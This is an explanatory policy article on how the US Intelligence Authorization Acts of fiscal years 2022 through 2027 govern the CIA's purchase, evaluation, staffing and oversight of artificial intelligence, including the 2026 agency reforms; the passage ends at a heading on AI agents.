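# Artificial intelligence provisions affecting the CIA in the Intelligence Authorization Acts

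## How an Intelligence Authorization Act binds the CIA

An Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA) is the yearly law in which the United States Congress authorizes funds for the country's intelligence agencies and sets rules for them. The intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and offices, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates their work. The statutes call each of the 18 an "element". Since about fiscal year 2022, Congress has used these acts to instruct the agencies on how to buy, govern, staff and report on artificial intelligence (AI). Few of the public AI instructions mention the CIA by name, and part of each act is secret, so it takes some work to determine the agency's obligations.

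An IAA authorizes spending up to certain amounts, but the money itself comes from appropriations acts, which other committees write. For fiscal year 2027, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the Senate's defense appropriations bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together. Under the National Security Act of 1947, an intelligence agency may spend appropriated money on intelligence activities only if Congress has specifically authorized it, which gives the IAA its leverage. Appropriators routinely weaken this leverage by adding a clause that deems the money authorized until that year's IAA passes.

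### Who writes the act, and how it becomes law

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence each draft a bill. The House committee typically writes and debates most of its version behind closed doors, then releases an unclassified text, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The two committees then negotiate a single version. Other committees give feedback on provisions that involve their subjects. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on Fiscal Year 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* describes the text of the 2023 act as a bipartisan agreement that incorporated such feedback.

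Congress usually passes the agreed text as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly policy law for the Pentagon, because the NDAA has passed every year for more than six decades, whereas a separate intelligence bill has to compete for floor time and deals largely with matters that members cannot discuss in public. Separate intelligence bills have sometimes failed, and none became law for fiscal years 2006 through 2009.

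This arrangement moves the final negotiations away from the people who know the subject best. On November 10, 2026, eleven senators asked the party leaders and the heads of the armed services committees to drop a provision on intelligence sharing with Israel. They did not address their letter to the committee that wrote the provision. The provision came from the Senate's intelligence bill, which the senators noted is "typically incorporated in the final NDAA" (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026).

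Four of the last five acts became law as part of a defense act, and the 2022 act became law as part of that year's large appropriations law.

| Fiscal year | Public law | Signed | Where the main AI provisions sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 117-103 | March 15, 2022 | Division X |
| 2023 | 117-263 | December 23, 2022 | Division F, sections 6701–6742 |
| 2024 | 118-31 | December 22, 2023 | Division G, mainly sections 7501 onward |
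| 2025 | 118-159 | December 23, 2024 | Division F, sections 6504–6506 |
| 2026 | 119-60 | December 18, 2025 | Division F, sections 6601–6604 and 6621 |

Section numbers start afresh each year, so it is easy to confuse provisions from different acts. Section 6602 of the 2026 act covers the agencies' development and use of AI, while section 6602 of Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) limits funds for new controlled access programs, which are especially restricted secret programs. Many provisions also amend earlier ones. The main example is the 2023 act's section 6702, on AI policy, and readers have to combine several years of text to find the current rule.

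### What has the force of law

The documents for fiscal year 2026 vary greatly in how strongly they bind the CIA. The statutory text has the most force. Section 6604 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* prohibits the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI application, on intelligence community systems, and the CIA must obey it like any other statute.

The classified Schedule of Authorizations, a table of the amounts that each program may spend, is just as binding. Section 6102 makes its figures the authorized ones, and the two committees state in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* that the schedule "has the status of law". For example, Congress publicly authorized $678,853,000 for the DNI's management account, and in the next subsection authorized whatever additional amounts the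 schedule specifies. The schedule is part of a longer secret document, the classified annex, which explains the figures and sets out the committees' intentions, but the committees claim the status of law only for the schedule.

The committees' directions rank below these. They appear in the joint explanatory statement, which is the committees' agreed account of what the act means, and in the report that each committee filed with its own bill. In one, the committees told the CIA Director and three other officials to report, by April 30, 2026, the five most harmful items that their agencies had caught over five years in prepublication review, the vetting of manuscripts written by current and former officers. The Senate Intelligence Committee version of the statement also incorporates every direction in the two committee reports and adds that the executive branch "shall comply with" them.

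A court probably would not treat the statement's directions as law. Section 6003 gives the statement the same effect as one from a conference committee, the body that reconciles House and Senate bills, and courts ordinarily treat such statements as evidence of what a statute means. But in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that committee-report language about how an agency should spend its money creates no legal requirement. The pressure to comply is mostly political, because the committees that wrote the directions will also write next year's act.

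"Sense of" language is weaker still because it only expresses an opinion. In the 2026 statement, the Senate and House intelligence committees expressed their sense that agencies "should seek to evaluate" the training data and model weights of AI systems they are considering. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.) They also said agencies should avoid, where practicable, any publicly available model found to contain information on Americans that its vendor obtained unlawfully. A CIA official could decline to do either without breaking a rule. Such language is not binding even when it appears in the statute itself, as in section 6505 of the 2025 act, a "sense of Congress" that encourages partnerships with private investors.

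The choice of verb matters most where the statute and its accompanying documents address the same subject. Section 6602 of the 2026 act requires the head of each element to track and evaluate the performance of the AI it buys or builds. In the explanatory statement, the committees "are of the view" that this should include, among other things, testing in real-world conditions. That wording is weaker than "direct", which they used one paragraph earlier to tell the community's chief information officer to coordinate with the Defense Department. An agency could therefore use a different method of evaluation, but it would have to defend its reading of the statute to the committees that drafted it.

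Agencies can fail to carry out even a plain statutory order. In section 6413 of the 2025 act, Congress required the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later the committees complained that the group did not exist and that the intelligence community had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". In public, they responded with another direction, allowing 30 days to create the group and 60 to brief them on it. The episode did not involve AI, but it is a reason not to assume that agencies met the AI deadlines in these acts.

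### How a provision reaches the CIA

Congress can impose a requirement on the CIA's Director specifically, impose one on the heads of all intelligence community elements, or order the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to write a policy that the CIA must follow.

A provision most clearly binds the CIA when it names the agency's Director. Congress did this in the 2023 act to create an office for the wellbeing of CIA staff. The 2026 act has a subtitle for the CIA alone, sections 6501 to 6505, whose headings cover notice of large expenditures, security at CIA installations, an annual workplace survey, a chaplain corps and a technical change to the agency's procurement powers. AI does not appear in any of those headings. The CIA title of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, is similar. It covers drones near CIA facilities,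 a technical point in education law, and security personnel.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) addresses the CIA's use of AI to declassify the archives of the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s. These archives became eligible for public release in October 2026. The Intelligence Committee "directs" the CIA to give priority to declassifying them, but only "supports" its use of appropriate AI tools to speed up the process.

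AI duties more often apply to the head of every element, which includes the CIA Director without naming the office. Section 6602's tracking requirement is one such duty, and section 6621, on measuring how well agencies adopt new technology, is part of the same community-wide effort. But Congress sometimes limits "each head of an element" to a list of agencies. Section 6305 of the 2026 act requires five listed agencies to survey their staff about bias in intelligence analysis, and the CIA is not one of them. It has only the lighter duty, shared by all elements, of encouraging its officers to answer a separate community-wide survey.

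Many of the other provisions reach the CIA through the DNI. According to a summary by House Intelligence Committee Democrats, Section 6702 of the 2023 act requires the DNI to establish policies for the effective and ethical use of AI, and requires each element of the intelligence community to designate a senior official for its AI work. The CIA can appoint that official immediately, but its other obligations under the section depend on the DNI's policies. If those policies are late or vague, the agency has less to comply with.

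The Senate's 2027 bill relies heavily on this method. It has eleven AI sections, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's summaries of them don't single out the CIA. Five assign work to the DNI, including guidance on "agentic" AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and a policy on labeling AI outputs that inform lethal targeting. Three concern the National Security Agency, and two concern IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. The last is a community-wide ban on models found to have generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, unless safeguards or a fix by the provider remove the problem.

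These new duties are in some tension with the rest of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill. It would authorize $568 million for the unclassified part of the DNI's management account, about 16 percent less than the year before, and would abolish the intelligence community's chief data officer position and its Innovation Unit. The classified part of the account could offset the cut, so the total change in funding is unknown. The 2026 statement also assumes that the community has a chief AI officer others can coordinate with, but in July 2026 Federal News Network reported that the post had no basis in statute and that it was unclear whether anyone was filling it. The House bill would write the post into law.

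### What secrecy keeps from view

The President's total budget request for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, is public. For fiscal year 2027 it was $81.9 billion, which the DNI disclosed on April 21, 2026. Apart from a few unclassified items, no further detail is public, including how much the CIA may spend on AI. The CIA figure in the public text of the legislation is for the agency's retirement and disability fund, which is $514 million in the 2025 act, the 2026 act and the Senate's 2027 bill.

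Section 6102 of the 2026 act sends the schedule to the President and the two appropriations committees. The President may not publish any part of the schedule, except to implement the budget or where a law requires disclosure. Under Senate rules, any senator may read the annex to the Senate committee's report. The public gets less detail. For example, according to the House committee's summary, its 2027 bill would "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, but Federal News Network pointed out that the unclassified text has no further specifics on the money.

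In the 2026 statement, the committees wrote that secrecy prevents them from disclosing many details of "funding levels and policy direction". An instruction to the CIA about a particular AI system could therefore appear only in the annex, so the absence of CIA-specific AI provisions in the public text is poor evidence that none exist. Even the House committee lacks full information, and it complained in its 2027 bill that the amount of intelligence funding missing from the budget documents it receives "is significant".

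### The fiscal year 2027 bills

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate committee, reported S. 4615 on May 20, 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar. The committee's written report followed on August 5, with additional and minority views. The House committee approved its own version at a closed meeting in July. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) lists AI first among the House bill's priorities, ahead of OSINT, or intelligence from publicly available sources.

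Neither bill needs its own floor vote if negotiators include an agreed text in the defense act. That act has been harder to pass than usual. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported on July 23 that the House had approved its version by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines. The Senate's version, S. 4784, had cleared committee. By November 13 the two armed services committees were settling the final text in an informal conference, according to *Congress Might Sneakily Use Lame Duck to Deeply Intertwine the U.S* (Ruebner, 2026), an opinion piece against the bills' provisions on Israel. Neither intelligence bill had become law by then.

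Finishing the bill in December would be normal. Harris (2023), in *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*, reported final passage of the 2024 act on December 14, 2023, and the President signed each of the last four acts between December 18 and 23. But this year, any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a new intelligence bill would start in committees under different leadership.

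## Buying AI and finding people who can use it

Congress put most of its rules on buying AI into the fiscal year 2023 act's title on emerging technologies, Title LXVII. According to House Intelligence Committee Democrats, the aim was to help smaller companies compete with large contractors to develop technology for the intelligence agencies. Large contractors already have the cleared staff and secure buildings that secret work requires, and can wait years for a decision. A start-up with good software often lacks both the secure buildings and the time to wait.

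In October 2023, ten months after the act became law, the CIA's chief cyber policy advisor, Dan Richard, said the agency was struggling to adopt commercial software quickly. Defense One's *The CIA's data-challenged AI imperative* reports that he told an online conference the CIA could spend several months putting together an application that companies were already using. He wanted the agency to use more commercial products. The CIA was also having trouble managing its own data, which faster purchasing would not solve.

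### Agreements outside the ordinary contract rules

Section 6711 extends other transaction authority to every intelligence agency. This authority lets agencies make agreements for research and prototypes outside the ordinary federal contracting rules. The agreements are still legally binding contracts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains, but the parties have more freedom over their terms. For example, they can set up a joint venture or consortium, or several agencies can fund one agreement.

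This power is based on two Defense Department statutes, one for research and one for prototypes. The prototype statute generally requires at least one "nontraditional" contractor to play a significant part in the project, although there are alternatives, such as sharing the cost. A company counts as nontraditional if it has not recently done defense work under the government's full cost-accounting standards. This favors newcomers, which can include very large commercial software companies.

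Under the U.S. Code, the DNI "may" use the authority but "shall" delegate it to the head of each element. The CIA Director must then, as far as practicable, delegate it to the official who makes the agency's research decisions, which would give someone who understands the technology the power to make the deal.

The statute allows agreements "of amounts not to exceed $75,000,000", which reads most naturally as a limit on the size of each agreement. The House Democrats' summary instead describes the section as authorizing $75 million for the DNI to use in this way. Agencies still have to pay for the agreements from their appropriations.

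Section 6711 probably changed less for the CIA than for most other agencies, because the CIA has had broad purchasing powers since the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. Other agencies can use some of these powers, but an agency head must first explain to the DNI in writing why the agency's existing powers are insufficient, and certify that its mission would suffer without the extra power or measurably benefit from it. Congress specified that this arrangement does not limit the CIA's independent use of these powers.

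### From prototype to production

Agencies plan their budgets long before they spend the money, so a prototype can succeed and still have no funds for production. Section 6713 created a pilot program for such projects. Its full text is in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. The CIA is one of six agencies it covers. Each year, the CIA Director is to send the DNI a ranked list of up to ten projects, and the DNI chooses at most ten from the whole community, out of a possible 60.

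For each project, the CIA Director must certify that the following year's budget request contains no money for it, that it meets the agency's criteria for production, and that the agency is willing to pay for it if more money becomes available. The Director also describes how the product would fit into the CIA's long-term budget. These requirements should screen out prototypes that the agency likes but has no plan to use.

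Selection mainly makes a project more visible to Congress. The DNI includes planned spending on the chosen projects, "if any", in the multiyear budget plan for Congress, and the agency gives each project its own budget exhibit. The Director must also consider the project when preparing the agency's budget. But the section sets aside no money for production, so a chosen project could still receive none, although the committees would be able to see that.

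The pilot in the House's original bill covered only projects from two federal programs that fund research at small businesses, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022). Section 6713 has no such restriction, so large contractors can benefit too.

Congress later told the intelligence community's Innovation Unit to use the pilot to move its own prototypes into production (*50 U.S.C. § 3034c*). The Senate's 2027 bill would abolish the unit. The pilot expires on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it, and the DNI's final report on the pilot must recommend whether to extend it.

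### Secure rooms and security approvals

The most sensitive classified work must take place in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets strict government security standards. SCIFs are expensive, and a company generally needs a government sponsor to have one, which makes it hard to win a first contract. In section 6715, Congress told the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to develop a plan to give small and medium-sized technology companies more access to SCIFs. According to the House Democrats, the section requires only the plan.

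Section 6605, which is outside the technology title, requires the DNI to write a policy on security clearances for company staff who work at the corporate level. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry association, had endorsed the provision and welcomed its passage (INSA, 2022).

Software must also pass a security review before an agency grants it an "authorization to operate" on a government system. A vendor authorized by one agency may have to repeat the process at the next. Section 6714 required the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department to have a single protocol in place by January 1, 2025, for recognizing each other's authorizations where appropriate, for data at the same or a lower level of classification. Vendors with an authorization could also supply updated versions without applying again, which is especially useful for AI companies because they release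 new models often. The section also called for a plan to address any shortage of staff who can grant authorizations, including recommendations on higher pay or other incentives.

Section 6712 required the DNI to plan for an "Office of Commercial Integration" in each appropriate agency to help companies that want to bid for contracts. The DNI also had to study whether such offices were a good idea. In addition, the section required a public website on how to do business with each agency.

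### What the CIA Director must certify before buying software

Most of the title is supposed to make buying easier, but one provision adds a step. Before the CIA signs, renews or extends a contract for an information technology or software system, its Director must certify three things to the DNI, according to the U.S. Code (50 U.S.C. 3334n):

- The system is the most up-to-date version available, or there is a reason for choosing an older one.
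- It is compatible with new technologies such as AI.
- The agency has reviewed it thoroughly, and no alternative product would meet its needs better.

The third point could help newer companies because it also applies to renewals, so the CIA is not supposed to keep an old supplier just because switching is inconvenient. How much this helps depends on how seriously the agency looks for alternatives. The DNI can also exempt agencies where meeting the requirements may pose security or operational risks. This could be a large exception for the CIA, since searching the market can reveal what the agency is working on.

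Section 6716 comes closest to the problem Richard described. It required a policy to make agencies follow existing federal rules on market research and commercial products. An agency would have to do an independent market analysis to determine whether a commercial product could do the job. The DNI had until December 23, 2023, two months after Richard spoke, to put the policy into effect. The policy covers only purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for contracts, so it excludes other transactions. Section 6741 adds a policy on standard terms for commercial software contracts, including continuous updates.

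### Training, hiring and borrowing people

Contracting officers who know only the ordinary rules are unlikely to use other transaction authority, and they need special training before they can sign such agreements. Section 6732 set a target for at least 75 percent of the intelligence community's contracting staff who mainly buy emerging technologies to have this training by October 1, 2024. The target applies to the community as a whole, so the community could meet it even if the CIA fell short.

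The same section required the DNI to establish, by January 1, 2024, training for mid-career and senior managers on how to identify, acquire and manage new technologies. Within two years of the training's start, each agency head must certify "whether" the agency's managers have completed it, so a CIA Director could comply by certifying that they had not.

Section 6601 of the 2023 act directed the heads of all intelligence community elements, "including the Director of the Central Intelligence Agency", to bring the median time for hiring a new employee below 180 days by the end of 2023. It applies to every kind of job, but slow hiring is a particular problem when recruiting software engineers, who can often get a private-sector offer within weeks. Hiring time is counted from the application and can end either when the person starts work or when the agency offers a start date, so an agency could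 meet the target with recruits who were still waiting to begin.

Polygraph tests make the target harder to reach. An industry report estimated that getting through one could take from 30 days to 18 months, according to Federal News Network. At the upper end, the polygraph alone would take three times the target for the whole process. The 2025 act requires the DNI's office to report to Congress on how long these tests take.

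Agencies can also borrow people from companies through a public-private talent exchange that the DNI's office launched in 2023. Company employees work temporarily at intelligence agencies, and intelligence officers work temporarily at companies. AI and machine learning is one of the exchange's main fields, along with commercial space, finance and economic security, and human capital. The officers are supposed to come back with new skills, and the companies' employees learn how the agencies work.

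Section 6506 of the 2025 act, which the Senate Intelligence Committee lists as an "enhancement of authority", raised the exchange's maximum stay from three years to five. It also bars private-sector employees in the program from access to trade secrets or proprietary information that would be commercially valuable to the company that sent them. Without this rule, an engineer on loan from an AI company might see how a competitor's system works. The rule may also make some of these people less useful, because an agency that wants help choosing between AI products could not show them everything it knows about the competing ones.

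Congress has considered other ways to bring in technical staff. The House committee's version of the 2023 act included an external board to advise the CIA on talent. The Senate's 2027 bill, S. 4615, includes an intelligence community technology fellowship named after former Senator Ben Sasse, according to the contents list published by Congress.

### The CIA's changes in 2026

On February 9, 2026, Director John Ratcliffe announced a new CIA acquisition framework. It centralizes vendor vetting and simplifies the security authorization of software, and the agency expected it to greatly reduce the time from identifying a need to having permission to use a product (CIA, 2026). The framework also sets out how the CIA can use its "unique authorities" to bring in prototypes quickly, though the announcement does not specify those authorities. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to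 New Tech* (2026) presented the change as part of competition with China. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the agency was forming partnerships with startups and industry leaders, in AI and other fields.

Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said on June 30 that before he took office, the CIA took an average of up to 24 months to acquire a new technology for use across the agency. The security assessment then added at least nine months, he said, and the whole process often took three years or more. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months by cutting procedures and giving decisions to the lowest possible level.

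Ratcliffe said the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which would previously have taken several years. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because he did not say how large the purchases were or how many involved AI. Some of them probably came before the new framework, which had been announced less than five months earlier, although FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* described them as a result of it.

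The CIA also reorganized the offices that handle technology. It turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and has no responsibility for offensive cyber operations or open-source intelligence. The Center for Cyber Intelligence became a mission center and took over the offensive work. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of access because, as Ratcliffe acknowledged, the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with". He also announced a "data sprint" to standardize data across the agency, which suggests that the problem Richard described in 2023 remained.

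Ratcliffe defended the changes by arguing that technology moves so fast that, under the old process, a product can be out of date by the time the CIA is ready to use it. He said the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," he said. He did not explain how the CIA would distinguish a smart risk from a bad one. A mistake with an AI system can also be harder to correct at an intelligence agency than at a company, because an analyst's error may have influenced a decision before anyone notices it.

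The CIA's announcement, Ratcliffe's speech and FedScoop's report don't mention the Intelligence Authorization Acts. Some of the changes resemble what Congress asked for in the 2023 act. The Office of Corporate Partnerships is similar to the proposed Office of Commercial Integration, and the CIA's faster security authorizations serve the same purpose as section 6714. But a CIA Director who wanted to buy software faster could easily have had both ideas without the acts.

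It is also unclear whether the changes help the small companies the committees had in mind. Ellis mentioned startups, but the companies Ratcliffe named in his speech were SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. At the same summit, Amazon's cloud division announced up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies that move their computing work to its services. Amazon said the CIA, a longtime customer, would look to use the program. The credits could save the agency money, but they would make it more dependent on a very large supplier.

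Section 6621 of the 2026 act requires the CIA Director to measure how well the agency is adopting new technologies and how they affect its operations. The Director must brief the intelligence and appropriations committees on the results by December 18, 2026, which should give them better evidence than a count of purchases.

The House's 2027 bill would also give the agencies an unspecified increase in funding for access to frontier models. Only a few companies make these models, so most of the money would probably go to them and to the large cloud providers that host the models.

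## Rules for choosing, testing and sharing AI systems

The CIA needs a reliable way to tell whether an AI system works, especially as it buys AI faster. Most of Congress' rules on this are in section 6702 of the 2023 act, which the 2024 and 2026 acts expanded. The rules work mainly through policies that the DNI writes.

### How section 6702 grew

In the 2022 act, Congress asked the DNI to plan an "artificial intelligence digital ecosystem", meaning the shared tools and processes that agencies need to build, test and update AI applications. Nine months later, in section 6702, it gave the DNI permanent duties. The original text, archived online by ETO AGORA as *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*, requires the DNI to set policies on acquiring, developing, using and maintaining AI. The stated purpose of these policies is to "accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI. The DNI must also advise agency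 heads on how to budget for it.

The head of each agency had to name a senior official to lead the agency's AI work, including purchasing, technology, staffing and finance. These officials meet regularly with the DNI. Congress set no deadline for the policies and said little about their content beyond requiring them to be consistent with the AI ethics principles of the DNI's office "or any successor guidance". That requirement is a weak safeguard because a DNI who found the principles inconvenient could replace them.

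Congress was more specific in section 7513 of the 2024 act. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7513*, the DNI had one year, until December 22, 2024, to establish policies that provide:

- a common vocabulary for AI and machine learning
- minimum guidelines for evaluating how well models perform
- minimum guidelines for tracking what else is affected when an agency retrains or retires a model
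- minimum documentation for AI that agencies buy, in line with what they require for their own systems where necessary
- minimum standards for documenting synthetic (artificially generated) training data, and data that developers have altered or filled in
- guidance on using models that another organization has trained and the agency will modify.

The third item addresses problems that changing one AI system can cause in another. For example, if the CIA retrains a translation model, a search tool that relies on its translations may start missing documents, and the people responsible for the model might never find out.

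Congress suggested several things the guidelines on evaluation could cover, including continuous monitoring, conditions for retiring a model, audits, and tests of whether an attacker could disable a model or extract private data. It introduced these with the words "such as by", so they are examples, and the DNI could probably comply without including all of them. The version in Title 50 of the U.S. Code also requires the DNI to review or revise each policy every year.

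Section 705 of the Senate's 2027 bill provides some indirect evidence that the DNI acted. It refers to each agency's inventory of AI uses, "consistent with guidance issued pursuant to" the provision that Congress added in the 2024 act, so the drafters apparently believed that the DNI had issued such guidance or soon would.

### What the 2026 act added

The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to bring the intelligence agencies closer to the rules for civilian agencies. Its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that the committee's version of section 6602 would apply AI procurement policies that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The committee hoped this would save money, help systems work together, and make agencies track how their models perform.

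The final text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), renames each agency's lead official the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. By December 18, 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse without significant changes. Under a new requirement, each agency's Chief AI Officer must then adopt a policy to promote sharing the custom code and other key parts of those systems, including model weights.

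Sharing could stop agencies from paying for the same work several times. But agencies only have to share as far as is practical and consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods. The CIA will often have a good reason to refuse, since a model trained on reports from its human sources might reveal what they said.

Section 6603 extends the DNI's AI policies to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. The Senate committee's version was broader, covering public models "used for intelligence purposes". The final text does not cover an analyst's use of a public chatbot on an unclassified computer, although the DNI's other AI policies could still apply.

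The section's clause on political bias says only that the new rules on public models and testing do not authorize intelligence officers to direct vendors to make a model favor a particular viewpoint. It does not rule out some other source of authority. The summary in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* overstates this by describing the clause as a ban. Amos Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, links the clause to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, doubts that it would prevent agencies from making vendors test for bias.

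The House Intelligence Committee's version of Section 6604, in its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), directs the DNI to write standards requiring agencies and their contractors to remove the DeepSeek application from national security systems. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security, which the CIA would need to study DeepSeek's models. The House text covers only DeepSeek and its successors, so other Chinese models would remain available. Section 612 of the Senate's 2027 bill would extend the removal requirement to all products and services from Chinese entities on any of three US government lists.

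Section 6504 of the 2025 act covers the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA). Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). The CIA can use this guidance, but the section does not require it to.

### Proposals that Congress dropped

A separate section of the Senate committee's 2026 bill would have set requirements for "high-impact" AI systems, consistent with the budget office's guidelines and with National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security. Sections 6601 to 6604 of the final act contain no equivalent, so the act has no special rules for the most consequential systems.

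Another Senate proposal addressed whether using a commercial model could count as "collection" of intelligence. This legal question arises because a model's training data may include information about Americans. The committee wanted to clarify that evaluating the training data should not settle the question. Without this assurance, an agency's lawyers might prefer not to examine the data closely.

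The House committee wanted the President to set common policies on using classified information to train AI, and to make as much of it available as practicable. It also wanted agencies to notify Congress whenever a security review of an AI system took longer than 60 days. Neither proposal is in sections 6601 to 6604. The notices would have been useful. Ratcliffe estimated that security assessments used to take at least nine months, which suggests that the CIA would have sent many.

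The House also proposed a much longer version of the NSA guidance, an "AI Security Playbook". It would have examined how a government project might build advanced AI in a highly secure facility. The final section leaves this out.

A proposal for the 2025 act would have created procedures for companies and researchers to warn the government about AI security risks, such as a model that helps design pathogens. ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024) lists it as defunct. The proposal also provided for government briefings to AI companies on foreign threats, and the Senate's 2027 bill revives those briefings as a three-year NSA pilot.

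### An example: a public language model on a classified network

Suppose the CIA wants to host a publicly available language model on a classified network to summarize intelligence reports.

A binding rule bars the CIA from choosing DeepSeek unless an exception applies. If the agency buys a model under a contract, the Director must also make the software certification. That requirement applies only to contracts, so it apparently wouldn't cover a model the agency downloads for free.

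**Checking how the vendor made the model.** The DNI's documentation policies bind the CIA, and section 6603 directs the DNI to apply them to public models "to the greatest extent possible". This qualification could matter a lot because AI companies often disclose little about their training data, so the CIA may be unable to get the records it would expect from its own engineers. The committees' requests about training data, model weights and unlawfully obtained information on Americans are advisory.

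Under section 6603, the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before acquiring them. But the section sets no deadline and doesn't explicitly require the CIA to test models there. It also calls for testing standards in proportion to risk, across common uses "including machine translation, object detection, and object recognition". These tasks are relatively easy to score. Summaries are harder because every sentence can be accurate while the summary omits the most important fact, so the CIA may have to develop its own test for them.

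Section 6602 requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to give agencies model contract terms on data rights, competition and compatibility with other products. The CIA must consider these terms but doesn't have to use them. Toh argues that agencies need such terms because a few companies dominate the market, but doubts that agencies will insist on them. Better terms would make it easier for an agency to leave a vendor whose product performed badly or raised safety concerns.

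**Monitoring the model in use.** The CIA Director must track and evaluate the model's performance, including its efficacy, safety, fairness and lawfulness. This duty is binding and does not depend on a policy from the DNI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's explanatory statement offers advice on how to carry it out. In the two committees' view, the agency should at least document where the training data came from, if that information is readily available, and keep testing the model. It should also decide in advance when to retrain or withdraw the model, and check whether it is helping the mission.

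If the chief information officer identifies an AI system as a good candidate for reuse, the CIA's Chief AI Officer must have a policy to promote sharing it. That policy may achieve little if the vendor's license prohibits the CIA from giving the model's weights to other agencies. The CIA would have needed to negotiate the right to share them when it bought the model, and Congress offers only advice for that stage.

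Sections 6602 and 6603 do not require anyone outside the CIA to approve the model before officers start using it.

### The comparison with the 2024 White House guidance

Toh welcomed the 2026 act's rules but called them "threadbare" compared with the White House guidance of 2024. That guidance named specific risks for agencies to reduce, such as unlawful discrimination, and ways to reduce them, including cost-benefit assessments, independent reviews, training and whistleblower procedures. Section 6602 instead lists broad qualities such as "safety" and "trustworthiness". Toh worries that evaluation could become a box-checking exercise unless agencies turn these words into concrete specifications and have an incentive to take the results seriously.

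Toh's comparison leaves out section 7513 of the 2024 act, which required the policies that sections 6602 and 6603 build on. Those policies cover documentation and performance in more detail. But they don't fill the main gap Toh identifies, because section 7513 does not mention discrimination or require an independent reviewer.

A better defense of the 2026 rules is that they are law. Toh notes that the fate of the Biden guidance is uncertain and that it gave agencies broad discretion to waive its safeguards. A president can rescind a memorandum at any time, while repealing section 6602 would take another act of Congress. Toh considers it progress that Congress did not leave the governance of national security AI to the executive branch alone.

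In substance, though, Toh's criticism seems right. The Senate committee proposed putting requirements for high-impact systems into law, but the final act left them out. Toh also warns that intelligence agencies could reconstruct personal data from commercial models trained on it. The committees' nonbinding request about unlawfully obtained information addresses only part of this problem, since companies can obtain a great deal of personal data lawfully.

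### A chief AI officer without a statute

The 2026 act assigns duties to a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer of the Intelligence Community, but no statute creates the post. Avril Haines, the DNI under President Biden, designated someone to fill it. The House's 2027 bill would establish the post by law within the DNI's office, according to Federal News Network. The officer would be the DNI's main adviser on AI and lead community-wide strategies for adopting AI.

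Section 6603 allows the DNI to designate any officer to set the testing standards, so this work can go ahead even if the post of chief AI officer is vacant. Congress did not provide a substitute for the chief AI officer in setting standards for secure testing environments or helping to identify reusable systems.

The DNI could solve this by appointing someone, as Haines did. Creating the post by law would make it harder to abolish and give Congress a specific official to question, but the DNI might still leave it vacant. The officer might also focus more on adoption than on safeguards. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House committee, said its bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race" (House Intelligence Committee (2026)).

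The Senate's 2027 bill would give the officer more duties, but its table of contents lists no section creating the post. If negotiators accept the Senate's new duties without the House's new post, even more of the rules will depend on an official the DNI is not explicitly required to appoint.

### The Senate's plans for AI agents

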